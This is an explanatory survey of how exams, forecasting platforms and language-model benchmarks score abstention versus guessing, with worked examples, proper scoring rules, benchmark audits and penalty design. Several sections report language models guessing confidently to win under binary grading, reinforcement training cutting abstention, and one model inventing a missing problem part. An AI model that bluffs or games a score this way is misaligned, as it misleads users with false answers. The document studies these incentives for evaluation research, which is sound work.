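# Scoring abstention and guessing in forecasts, classifiers and language-model tests

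## Terms, scores and a worked test with three test-takers

Exams, forecasting tournaments and language-model benchmarks all turn a set of answers into a score, and their scorers must decide what a missing answer is worth. People who want a high score will answer or abstain depending on which earns more, and developers tune language models under the same pressure. Scoring can fail in two opposite ways, by rewarding guessing or by rewarding test-takers for answering only the easy questions.

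Binary grading gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention (a blank or an "I don't know"). It therefore rewards guessing, since a guess sometimes earns a point and never loses one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) imagine a Model A that always signals when it is unsure and never states a falsehood, and a Model B that differs only in guessing whenever it is unsure. Model B scores higher under binary grading. Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps explain why hallucinations, plausible but false statements from a language model, survive the later stages of training. They argue from incentives and do not estimate how large the effect is.

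OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article published alongside the paper, compares two real models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that shows only the share of correct answers would put o4-mini two points ahead without showing that it made almost three times as many errors. If the two models knew the same things, which may not be true, about one in 25 of o4-mini's extra answers was right.

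The opposite failure, called cherry-picking here, is raising one's score by choosing which questions to answer, without knowing any more. It appears when blanks are left out of the average. If a teacher marks only the questions a student chose to answer, the student does best to answer only the surest one. Kalai and colleagues mention the extreme case, a model that says "I don't know" to everything and so never errs. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) object that people who commission forecasts need answers to particular questions, including hard ones, so the skill of "trying to answer easier questions so one scores better" should not be rewarded.

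### Coverage and two kinds of accuracy

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions asked. Coverage is the share of questions that the test-taker answered. Accuracy on attempted questions divides the correct answers by the questions answered; one minus this figure is the selective risk, which researchers often plot against coverage. A single identity ties the measures together:

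accuracy = coverage × accuracy on attempted questions

The product is 48% × 46%, or about 22%, for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% × 24%, or about 24%, for o4-mini. The two models have nearly the same accuracy because o4-mini attempts about twice as many questions but gets about half as large a share of its answers right.

Terms vary between fields. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), who introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, call the two measures "overall correct" and "correct given attempted". On the forecasting platform Metaculus, "coverage" means the proportion of a question's lifetime during which a forecaster had an active prediction.

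Models can rank differently on accuracy over all questions than on accuracy over attempted questions. In Wei and colleagues' 2024 results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all SimpleQA questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%. But GPT-4o attempted 99% of the questions and Claude 65%, and on attempted questions Claude led by about 44% to 39%. These figures don't show whether Claude skipped questions it would have got wrong or questions it could have answered correctly, because a skipped question leaves no answer to grade.

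The "hallucination rate" in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge, raises a similar doubt. It is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Abstentions count in the denominator, so a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In late 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model on this test, at 79%. Two versions of Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed at 8% by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model judging by the parameter count in its name. A few months earlier, the lowest rate on the company's list was 1%, for the still smaller MiniCPM5-1B. Small models with such low rates probably declined many questions, but the ranking by hallucination rate doesn't show whether they did.

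Coverage also depends on what the grader accepts as an abstention. SimpleQA asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst but adds, without being sure, that Virgil van Dijk also scored counts as incorrect, because SimpleQA's rule treats a hedged contradiction as a contradiction. *AA-Omniscience* treats as "not attempted" a reply that says it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment but suggests two philosophers, one of them the right one. SimpleQA's rule could well count that reply as incorrect. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with their automatic grader on only two, so the grader seems to apply the rule faithfully. The choice of rule still affects both coverage and accuracy on attempted questions.

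### Calibration and proper scoring rules

To decide when to abstain, test-takers need some idea of how likely they are to be right. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events or answers turn out true. If someone is well calibrated, about three quarters of the answers they give with 75% confidence are correct. Wei and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. They asked models to state their confidence in each answer, and they asked a model the same question 100 times to see whether the answers it repeated most were right most often. Stated confidence rose with accuracy but was consistently too high. For o1-preview, the best-calibrated model in the study, the frequency of an answer was a better guide to accuracy, roughly matching how often the answer was right.

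Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't tell anyone which days will be wet. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore also ask for sharpness, meaning forecasts concentrated on few outcomes. A good score has to reward both calibration and sharpness.

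A scoring rule also has to prevent gaming. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, observed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that forecasters may find it easier to analyse the scoring system than the weather, and so forecast something other than what they expect. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive because a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true belief. The rule is strictly proper if no other report does equally well.

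Some plausible rules fail this requirement. One such rule sets the score equal to the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* applies it to the question of whether a fair die will land on six. The honest forecast of about 17% scores 0.72 on average, while a forecast of 5%, which the forecaster does not believe, scores 0.80.

Two strictly proper rules are the most common in practice. For a yes-or-no event, let *p* be the stated probability, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

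- Brier score = (*p* − *o*)². Lower is better, from 0 for a confident correct forecast to 1 for a confident wrong one.
- Log score = ln(probability given to the outcome that occurred). Higher is better; the maximum is 0 and there is no minimum.

Brier's original formula added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double those used here. Before comparing numbers across papers, readers also need to check whether higher or lower scores are better. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards to maximise, while the 2025 review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* reports that most of the more recent literature minimises them.

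We can see why honesty is optimal by comparing the expected scores of three possible reports from a forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance.

| Report | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 30% (the true belief) | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |

If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* and reports *r*, the expected score in the Brier column is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)². The first term measures how uncertain the event is and does not depend on the report. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when *r* = *q*.

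The log and Brier scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. Moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% raises the log score by less than 0.01 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not. The Brier score barely changes in either case.

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who answers a question does best by reporting their true probability, but the rule does not determine whether they should answer. The *q*(1 − *q*) term is small for near-certain events and reaches its maximum, 0.25, for a coin toss, so forecasters can improve their average Brier score by avoiding uncertain questions. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster whose average is *p*(1 − *p*), with *p* below one half, should skip every question whose probability lies between *p* and 1 − *p*, even when they know that probability exactly. With an average of 0.09, that means skipping everything between 10% and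 90%. A forecast between 30% and 70% is certain to worsen that average, because it scores worse than 0.09 whichever way the question resolves. Gneiting and Raftery regard scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Metaculus now uses a peer score, which compares a forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question.

### Three test-takers with the same knowledge

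The following example shows both failures. Three people take a test with 100 questions. All three have the same chances of being right: 99% on 20 of the questions, 90% on another 40, and 30% on the remaining 40. They know their chance on each question, so they are perfectly calibrated. They differ only in which questions they choose to answer.

The guesser answers every question. The honest abstainer answers only when more than 50% sure, so it attempts the 99% and 90% questions and skips the rest. The cherry-picker answers only the 20 easiest. Their expected results are as follows.

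| | Right | Wrong | Blank | Accuracy | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 67.8 | 32.2 | 0 | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Honest abstainer | 55.8 | 4.2 | 40 | 55.8% | 93% |
| Cherry-picker | 19.8 | 0.2 | 80 | 19.8% | 99% |

The guesser has the highest accuracy. Its entire lead over the honest abstainer comes from the 40 hard questions, where it gets 12 more right answers and 28 more wrong ones. Binary grading gives credit for the 12 right answers without penalizing the 28 errors. Because an extra answer never lowers the total, guessing can't score worse than abstaining, even with bad luck.

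Accuracy on attempted questions ranks the cherry-picker first. Under this score, an extra answer helps only if its chance of being right exceeds the test-taker's average so far. A test-taker at 99% therefore has reason to skip a question they would get right nine times in ten. The cherry-picker skips 40 such questions, losing 36 expected right answers to raise accuracy by six percentage points.

Asking for probabilities does not fix this. Suppose each person gives an honest probability of being right with every answer, and the examiner averages the Brier scores over only the questions that person answered. The guesser gets about 0.122, the honest abstainer 0.063 and the cherry-picker 0.010. Lower is better, so the cherry-picker wins again, even though the Brier score is strictly proper on each question.

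Publishing both accuracies lets readers see the pattern, but it gives no ranking when a different test-taker leads on each. SimpleQA and *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) combine the two into their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either part is low. On the worked test, this gives the honest abstainer 69.8, the guesser 67.8 and the cherry-picker 33.0. The order looks right, but the honest abstainer leads the guesser by only two points, and Wei and colleagues concede that the measure can still reward guessing.

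A good design has to meet two demands. First, a person who answers when sure enough and otherwise says "I don't know" should expect a higher score than the same person would get by guessing. Second, skipping questions one can answer should lower the score, as when the cherry-picker leaves the forty 90% questions blank. Accuracy meets only the second demand, because it penalizes honest abstention as well as avoidance. Accuracy on attempted questions puts the honest abstainer well ahead of the guesser, but it does so by rewarding every kind of abstention, including the cherry-picker's. How sure is "sure enough" depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The 50% threshold in the example suits a test that deducts one point for each error, and a heavier penalty would raise it.

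## Checking whether a test rewards guessing

Readers can usually tell from a test's published scoring rules whether it rewards guessing, without running a model on it. The check takes four steps.

1. Find the headline metric, the number people quote when they say how well a system did.
2. Look up what an abstention earns under that metric. If the rules don't mention abstentions, work out what the grader would do with the reply "I don't know".
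3. Compare this with the expected score of a poor guess.
4. See which number the leaderboard ranks by, because it may not be the one that the test's designers recommend.

The third step takes a little arithmetic. A guess beats abstaining when its chance of being right is greater than

(abstention − wrong) ÷ (right − wrong)

where each word stands for the points that such a reply earns. If a wrong answer and an abstention earn the same, this break-even chance is zero, and even the poorest guess is worth making. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, compared the payoffs on four long-established benchmarks. On MMLU and HellaSwag, which are multiple-choice tests with four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 on average and an abstention earns nothing. On GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming) a model has to write its own answer, so a blind guess is nearly worthless,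 but it still can't score below "I don't know".

The fourth step identifies tests that reward guessing even though their designers didn't intend it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their 2025 preprint, that people often quote accuracy alone for SimpleQA, against its designers' intentions. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, also report a calibration error, but their primary metric is accuracy. A low calibration error wouldn't show that a model abstains when unsure, because a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

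Grading mistakes can further increase the reward for bluffing. Many benchmarks use a language model as the grader, and Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

### Why abstaining never pays under binary grading

Kalai and colleagues state in Observation 1 that, under binary grading, abstaining never gives the highest expected score, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

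Suppose a question has a finite list of possible replies, each scoring 1 or 0. Every abstention scores 0, and at least one other reply scores 1. The test-taker knows all this but not which replies are correct. Since they are certain that at least one is correct, the probabilities they give to each reply being correct must add up to at least 1, so at least one of those probabilities is above zero. A reply's expected score equals its probability of being correct, so giving that reply has a higher expected score than abstaining, which scores zero.

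With *n* candidate answers, the best guess has at least a 1 in *n* chance of being right. Someone guessing a stranger's birthday with no other information therefore expects to gain about 1/365 of a point. These small gains add up over thousands of questions.

Under Observation 1, a reply that the test-taker knows to be wrong only ties with a blank. The observation also holds only if a question has a correct answer other than "I don't know". Some questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, don't have one. In one of them, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, the test-taker must say who likely planted the bomb, and the answer key lists "I don't know" as correct. Kalai and colleagues add that giving a model a search engine doesn't change the result, because guessing still beats a blank whenever the search fails to find the answer.

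This proof shows what a test-taker should do to maximise their score, but it doesn't show whether language models behave that way.

### The ten benchmarks and their successors

Kalai and colleagues applied the same kind of check to ten benchmarks and found binary grading in nine. The benchmarks came from four leaderboards: Stanford's HELM Capabilities, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, and the SWE-bench and HLE leaderboards.

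| Benchmark | Task | How a reply earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Right option |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | Right option |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning | Right option |
| BBH | 23 mixed reasoning tasks | Right option or exact match |
| MATH (level 5) | Competition mathematics | Equivalent to the reference answer |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Equivalent to the reference answer |
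| HLE | Expert-level questions | Right option or equivalent answer |
| IFEval | Following instructions such as "use no commas" | Meets the instructions |
| SWE-bench | Fixing real software faults | Passes the tests |
| WildBench | Real user requests | Mark from 1 to 10 by a language model |

Ten tests is a small sample, and the researchers picked it themselves. They defend their choice by noting that Google, OpenAI and Stanford's AI Index all reported results on several of these tests.

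WildBench is the exception, but it may reward guessing more strongly than the other nine. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a "fair" reply with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues infer from this wording that "I don't know" may score in the lower band, though they did not measure how the grader treats abstentions. If "I don't know" does score there, the break-even chance is negative, and a model would gain by answering even when its answer is certain to be wrong. A test that gives partial credit can therefore still reward guessing, so an auditor should check whether an abstention earns more than a wrong answer.

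By late 2026 two of the four leaderboards were no longer in active development. Updates to the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped in 2025, and the documentation for Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* now refers readers to a maintenance-mode policy. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one number, is more current. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists a 1,000-question version of HLE at 10% of the index. This version allows one attempt per question and compares the reply with a reference answer, so "I don't know" still gets no credit.

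The index also gives 15% of its weight to *AA-Omniscience*, split into 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the same weights in *AA Intelligence Index*, in a snapshot dated 2 November 2026. This component discourages weak guesses, although the index rewards guessing on another test. By the published weights, a model that answers half the questions correctly, gets a quarter wrong and skips the rest gains from one more guess only if that guess has at least a 67% chance of being right.

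### The cost of abstaining on SimpleQA

In a *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested OpenAI's o4-mini and its successor GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. They first asked the questions without mentioning scoring, then asked them again and told the models to make their best guess because only correct answers earn credit.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
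| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the questions came without a scoring rule, o4-mini was 4.6 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made more than three times as many errors. OpenAI's 2025 figures had shown the same pattern with a narrower gap. They didn't show whether o4-mini's lead came from greater knowledge or only from more guessing. In the second run, both models guessed and GPT-5-mini was more accurate, so o4-mini's lead came from guessing more.

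The two runs also give a rough estimate of GPT-5-mini's accuracy on questions it had left unanswered. Its extra answers covered about 62% of the questions, raising the share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 55.9. If its other answers stayed much the same, about one in eleven of the new guesses was right.

### Does grading cause hallucination?

An audit can establish what a score rewards, but whether scores make models hallucinate is a separate question. Kalai and colleagues wrote in OpenAI's 2025 article that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Hallucinations could arise or persist because of the statistics of pretraining, the rewards used in later training, or developers' choice of which model to release. The kinds of evidence for these three explanations differ greatly.

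#### Pretraining

Language models first learn to predict the next word in a huge body of text, before benchmark scores affect their training. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage alone can be expected to make models produce falsehoods, even if the text contains no errors.

The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that no pattern predicts. If a birthday never appears in the training text, the model cannot work it out. A method due to Alan Turing uses the number of facts that appear exactly once to estimate how many are missing. If many of the birthdays in a sample appear only once, the sample has probably missed many others. A well-fitted pretrained model also matches the training text in how often it gives a date and how often it gives "I don't know" in response to such questions. It will therefore name dates for the missing birthdays too, and nearly all of them will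 be wrong. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which appear in the text many times.

The proof assumes an idealised setting in which facts are random and independent and the model meets a weak form of calibration. Kalai and colleagues report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship. The bound identifies a source of hallucination unrelated to grading. Later training can still teach a model to abstain, so hallucination isn't inevitable in a finished product, but benchmarks can affect only how much of it developers remove at that stage.

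#### Training rewards

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model scores each reply and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, Observation 1 also applies to the training.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on competition mathematics with a reward of this kind. Afterwards the models declined between 0% and 8% of a set of unanswerable word problems, and in some cases refusal rates fell by more than 80% from their level before training. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward, the three larger models declined 79% to 85% of the unanswerable word problems and most of a set of unanswerable factual questions.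 The smallest model barely changed, declining 4% of the word problems. Changes in accuracy on answerable mathematics ranged from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 10, with the largest losses on a set of only 40 problems.

The two versions of the training differ only in that tenth of the problems, so this is good evidence that rewards change how often models abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar result by changing the reward for abstaining directly. But Shi and colleagues' test problems had no answer, while SimpleQA's questions have answers that a model may or may not know.

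*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of questions. It includes more than 35,000 that a model should decline because they rest on false premises, leave out necessary details or have no known answer. Its main measure is the share of these that the model declines. Across 20 models, size made almost no difference to this share. Training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where that training raises accuracy. In one case a model invented the missing part of a problem and then solved it. The reasoning traces often included doubts that were missing from the final answers.

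The 24% comes from only two pairs of models. Both reasoning models had learned mainly by imitating worked solutions from stronger models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a right-or-wrong reward. A better test in the same study uses Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly rose as the model learned from example replies and then from preferences between replies, but fell after the final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The stages differ in their training data as well as their rewards, so the result fits the incentive account but is weaker evidence than Shi and colleagues' experiment.

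The effect may also spread to tasks unlike those used in training. Ravikumar cites work by Yin and colleagues in which training on GSM8K, which involves no tools, made models more likely to hallucinate tool use when no suitable tool was available.

None of this yet shows that leaderboards contribute to guessing. A training reward differs from a benchmark score, even when both use binary grading. As Ravikumar notes, reforming a benchmark changes the training signal only where developers also train on that benchmark.

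#### Choosing which model to release

The case against leaderboards therefore depends mostly on how developers use the scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, methods and finished models by score, and so tend to pass over versions that abstain more.

This is the least tested part of the account. When Santosh Vempala presented his work with Kalai and colleagues in December 2025, he called it "entirely theoretical". The *Nature* version adds an experiment with four frontier models, in which a simple consistency check cut errors but also lowered accuracy when the questions didn't state the scoring rule. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. The experiment demonstrates the incentive, but it doesn't show any developer acting on it. OpenAI itself released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, a factual test.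 SimpleQA is one of dozens of benchmarks, and the company may have given others more weight.

Kalai and colleagues concede that hallucination rates have "decreased substantially since early models", while accuracy was the usual headline metric. Accuracy-based rankings therefore can't be enough on their own to keep hallucination rates high. They may still have slowed the decline, which is closer to what the paper argues, but nobody has measured how much faster rates would have fallen under different scoring.

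#### Rival explanations

An alternative explanation is that people prefer confident answers. Developers commonly train models on judgements about which of two replies is better, and if the judges favour the reply that sounds surer, models will learn to sound sure whatever the benchmarks reward. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly suggest that longer reasoning often made abstention worse because reward models favour definitive answers, but they did not test this. Their Tülu results give it little support, since training on preferences mostly raised abstention, although preference data need not come from human raters. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues reproduces an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 is well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Either explanation could account for that change.

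In an essay responding to the OpenAI paper, Wei Xing, an assistant professor at the University of Sheffield, argued that users accustomed to confident answers would abandon ChatGPT if it said "I don't know" even 30% of the time. Estimating uncertainty also takes more computation. The consistency check in the *Nature* experiment calls the model three times instead of once. If Xing's prediction about users is right, a company could do well on a reformed leaderboard and still sell a model that guesses.

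A more radical objection is that no scoring rule can teach models when to abstain, because they can't tell when they should. *Incentives or Ontology?*, a 2025 rebuttal of the OpenAI paper, argues that the architecture gives a language model no way to detect that it lacks grounds for an answer, and concludes that better benchmarks can change its behaviour only slightly. The SimpleQA results count against the strong form of this claim. GPT-5-mini was right on about 43% of the questions it chose to answer. When told to guess, it was right on only about 9% of the extra questions it answered, by the rough estimate above, so its abstentions tracked its knowledge fairly well.

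*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten open models just before they produced the first word of a reply. It compared each model's strongest tendency to start an answer with its strongest tendency to start an abstention. This measure correctly ranked pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question about 81% of the time, yet the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Components in the earlier layers increased the tendency to answer, and later ones reduced it, often by too little. A small classifier using these components' activity chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12 percentage points more often than the models' own leaning did. The models therefore contained usable information that wasn't reflected in their leaning. The experiment doesn't show whether training rewards, human preferences or something else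 made the tendency to answer too strong.

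## Choosing the penalty for a wrong answer

Most of the benchmarks in the audit reward guessing because a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank. A scorer can change this by deducting points for wrong answers. The size of the deduction determines how confident a test-taker must be for answering to have a higher expected score than leaving a blank.

### From penalty to threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is

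*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* = *p*(1 + *L*) − *L*

Answering beats a blank when this is above zero, which happens when *p* is greater than

*t* = *L*/(1 + *L*)

This is the confidence threshold. To get a threshold of *t*, a scorer can set *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Expected score of an answer with an 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
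| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 |

The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues pairs the 0.75 threshold with a penalty of 2. This is a misprint, since a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of about 0.67. The *Nature* version has the correct value, 3.

High thresholds need very large penalties. Moving from 90% to 99% means raising *L* from 9 to 99.

The derivation assumes that test-takers want the highest expected score, but some have other goals. For example, a candidate who only wants to pass and is one point short of the pass mark at the last question should answer it, however unsure they are, because they would fail with either a wrong answer or a blank.

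### Credit for a blank

A scorer who wants to avoid negative marks can give *t* points for a blank and 0 for an error. The expected score for answering is then *p*, so answering has the higher expected score when *p* exceeds *t*, as before. Kalai and colleagues point out that one scheme is a rescaling of the other. Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* turns 1, *t* and 0 into 1, 0 and −*L*. This conversion is the same for everyone, so it doesn't change the ranking.

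Giving credit for blank answers changes how the scores look. With a credit of 0.75 points per blank, someone who leaves a 100-question test blank gets 75 points. Kalai and colleagues nevertheless used credits in their main experiment because they find the incentive easier to understand. If a blank earns 75% of a point, a guess has to be more than 75% likely to be right to be worth making.

Researchers also use other scales. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 − *t* for a correct answer and −*t* for a wrong one, so the expected score for answering is *p* − *t*. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) counts losses from a perfect score. All four versions below set a threshold of 75%.

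| Scale | Correct | Blank | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error penalty | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Credit for a blank | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Answering worth *p* − *t* | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Loss from a perfect score (lower is better) | 0 | 1 | 4 |

A scheme can also combine a penalty with a credit. One prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) offers a language model 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error. The break-even formula from the audit gives (0.4 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1), a threshold of 70%.

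### Chow's rule

Engineers working on machine recognition faced the same choice decades earlier, when they had to decide how often a character-reading machine should reject an unclear character instead of labelling it. C. K. Chow published on character recognition in 1957 and set out the optimum rejection rule and its trade-off between errors and rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

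*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes Chow's model as minimising the expected penalty, with one penalty for a wrong label and another for a rejection. The classifier finds the label with the lowest expected penalty, then rejects the case if even that is higher than the penalty for a rejection. If the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct label and *c* for a rejection, the classifier should answer when its confidence is above 1 − *c*. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty for a rejection is 0.2, so the threshold is 80%. The classifier doesn't have to distinguish 88% confidence from 96%, because it should answer in both cases.

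Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, write the rule with three costs:

(cost of rejecting − cost of a correct label) ÷ (cost of an error − cost of a correct label)

This ratio is the largest chance of error worth accepting. Treating the exam scores as losses (−1 for a correct answer, 0 for a blank and *L* for an error) gives a ratio of 1/(1 + *L*), and subtracting that from one gives the threshold *t*. The threshold for an exam with an error penalty is therefore a case of Chow's rule.

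### Scoring the three test-takers

The three test-takers from the worked example have the following expected totals under penalties of 1, 3 and 9.

| | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 35.6 | −28.8 | −222 |
| Honest abstainer | 51.6 | 43.2 | 18 |
| Cherry-picker | 19.6 | 19.2 | 18 |

With a penalty of 1 or 3, the honest abstainer scores well above the other two. It does not when they are scored by accuracy or by accuracy on attempted questions.

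At *L* = 9 the honest abstainer and the cherry-picker tie. They differ only on the 40 questions where each has a 90% chance of being right, and 90% is the threshold for this penalty. The expected score for answering one of these questions is 0.9 − 0.1 × 9, which is zero, so answering all 40 adds nothing on average. With a penalty of 19, which sets the threshold at 95%, the cherry-picker would lead by 16 to −24. It would deserve that lead, because skipping questions with a 90% chance is sensible caution at that penalty. Skipping them is avoidance only when the penalty is below 9.

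The two can have the same expected score and still get quite different scores on the day. If the questions are independent, the standard deviation of the honest abstainer's total is about 4 points at *L* = 1 and about 19 at *L* = 9, where one error cancels nine correct answers. A test with a heavy penalty therefore needs more questions to rank people reliably.

The penalty works against cherry-picking because the total covers a fixed set of questions. Each answer adds its own expected value, and a blank adds zero, whatever happens on the other questions. Skipping a question above the threshold therefore always lowers the expected total. Both Terven and colleagues and Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, give an identity that, on the penalty scale, becomes

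score per question asked = (1 + *L*) × coverage × (accuracy on attempted questions − *t*)

At *L* = 3, the cherry-picker has a larger margin over the threshold than the honest abstainer (24 percentage points versus 18). But it scores less than half as much, because its coverage is 20% and the honest abstainer's is 60%.

The scorer must divide the total score by the number of questions asked. Dividing by the number answered would give the cherry-picker 0.96 and the honest abstainer 0.72, so skipping answerable questions would again raise the score.

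### Multiple-choice questions

A traditional penalty for multiple-choice exams makes a blind guess worth zero on average. With *k* options, each wrong answer loses 1/(*k* − 1) points, which is a third of a point for four options and a quarter for five. Someone who picks at random among four options gets, on average, one right for every three wrong, and the three deductions cancel the point.

This penalty sets the threshold at only 1/*k*, or 25% with four options. The best guess always has at least that chance of being right, so leaving a blank never has a higher expected score than guessing, and has the same expected score only when every option looks equally likely. A candidate who can rule out one of four options and guesses among the rest gains a ninth of a point on average.

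If the worked test had four options per question, this penalty would give the guesser 57.1 points and the honest abstainer 54.4. The penalty removes the average gain from random guessing, but people who are 30% sure still do better by answering. A scorer who wants answers only from people who are at least 75% sure needs a penalty of 3, however many options there are.

### Setting the threshold from the harm of errors

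A scorer can choose a threshold by comparing how far an error and a blank each fall short of a correct answer. If an error falls short by *K* times as much as a blank, the threshold is 1 − 1/*K* and the penalty is *K* − 1.

At a help desk, a blank might mean that a colleague spends five minutes finding the answer, while a wrong answer might lead to 50 minutes of repairs. *K* is then 10, so the system should answer only when it is more than 90% sure, and the matching penalty is 9. Using *K* itself as the penalty makes the test too strict, especially when *K* is small. If an error does twice as much harm as a blank, the penalty should be 1, which sets the threshold at 50%. A penalty of 2 would raise it to 67%.

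The penalty is hard to choose because the harm from a wrong answer varies from one use to another. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than misstating how many people a lift can carry. Overestimating the lift's capacity is also more dangerous than underestimating it. They call a penalty based on real harm impractical for a general benchmark, because it would depend on the problem, the application and the users.

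Developers' published guidance doesn't settle how large the penalty should be. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is consistent with any penalty greater than zero. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error, which implies a confidence threshold of 50% for answering. Kalai and colleagues consider this penalty arguably better than none, but unsuitable for some uses.

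A single confidence threshold can also be wrong within one task. Suppose that missing a disease costs 10, a false alarm costs 1 and referring the patient to a specialist costs 0.5. By Chow's reasoning, a screening system should declare the patient healthy if the chance of disease is below 5%, declare the patient ill if it is above 50%, and refer everyone in between. "Healthy" therefore requires 95% confidence and "ill" only 50%. Guan and colleagues add that such costs are usually unknown in practice. Their method avoids setting them by placing separate limits on the shares of positive and negative cases that a classifier may decline to classify.

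Errors and abstentions may also have consequences that are hard to compare, such as injuries and hours of staff time. Franc and colleagues study two alternatives. A designer can set a maximum error rate among the answers and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise errors. They prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's model, which is to answer when the risk of error is below some cut-off.

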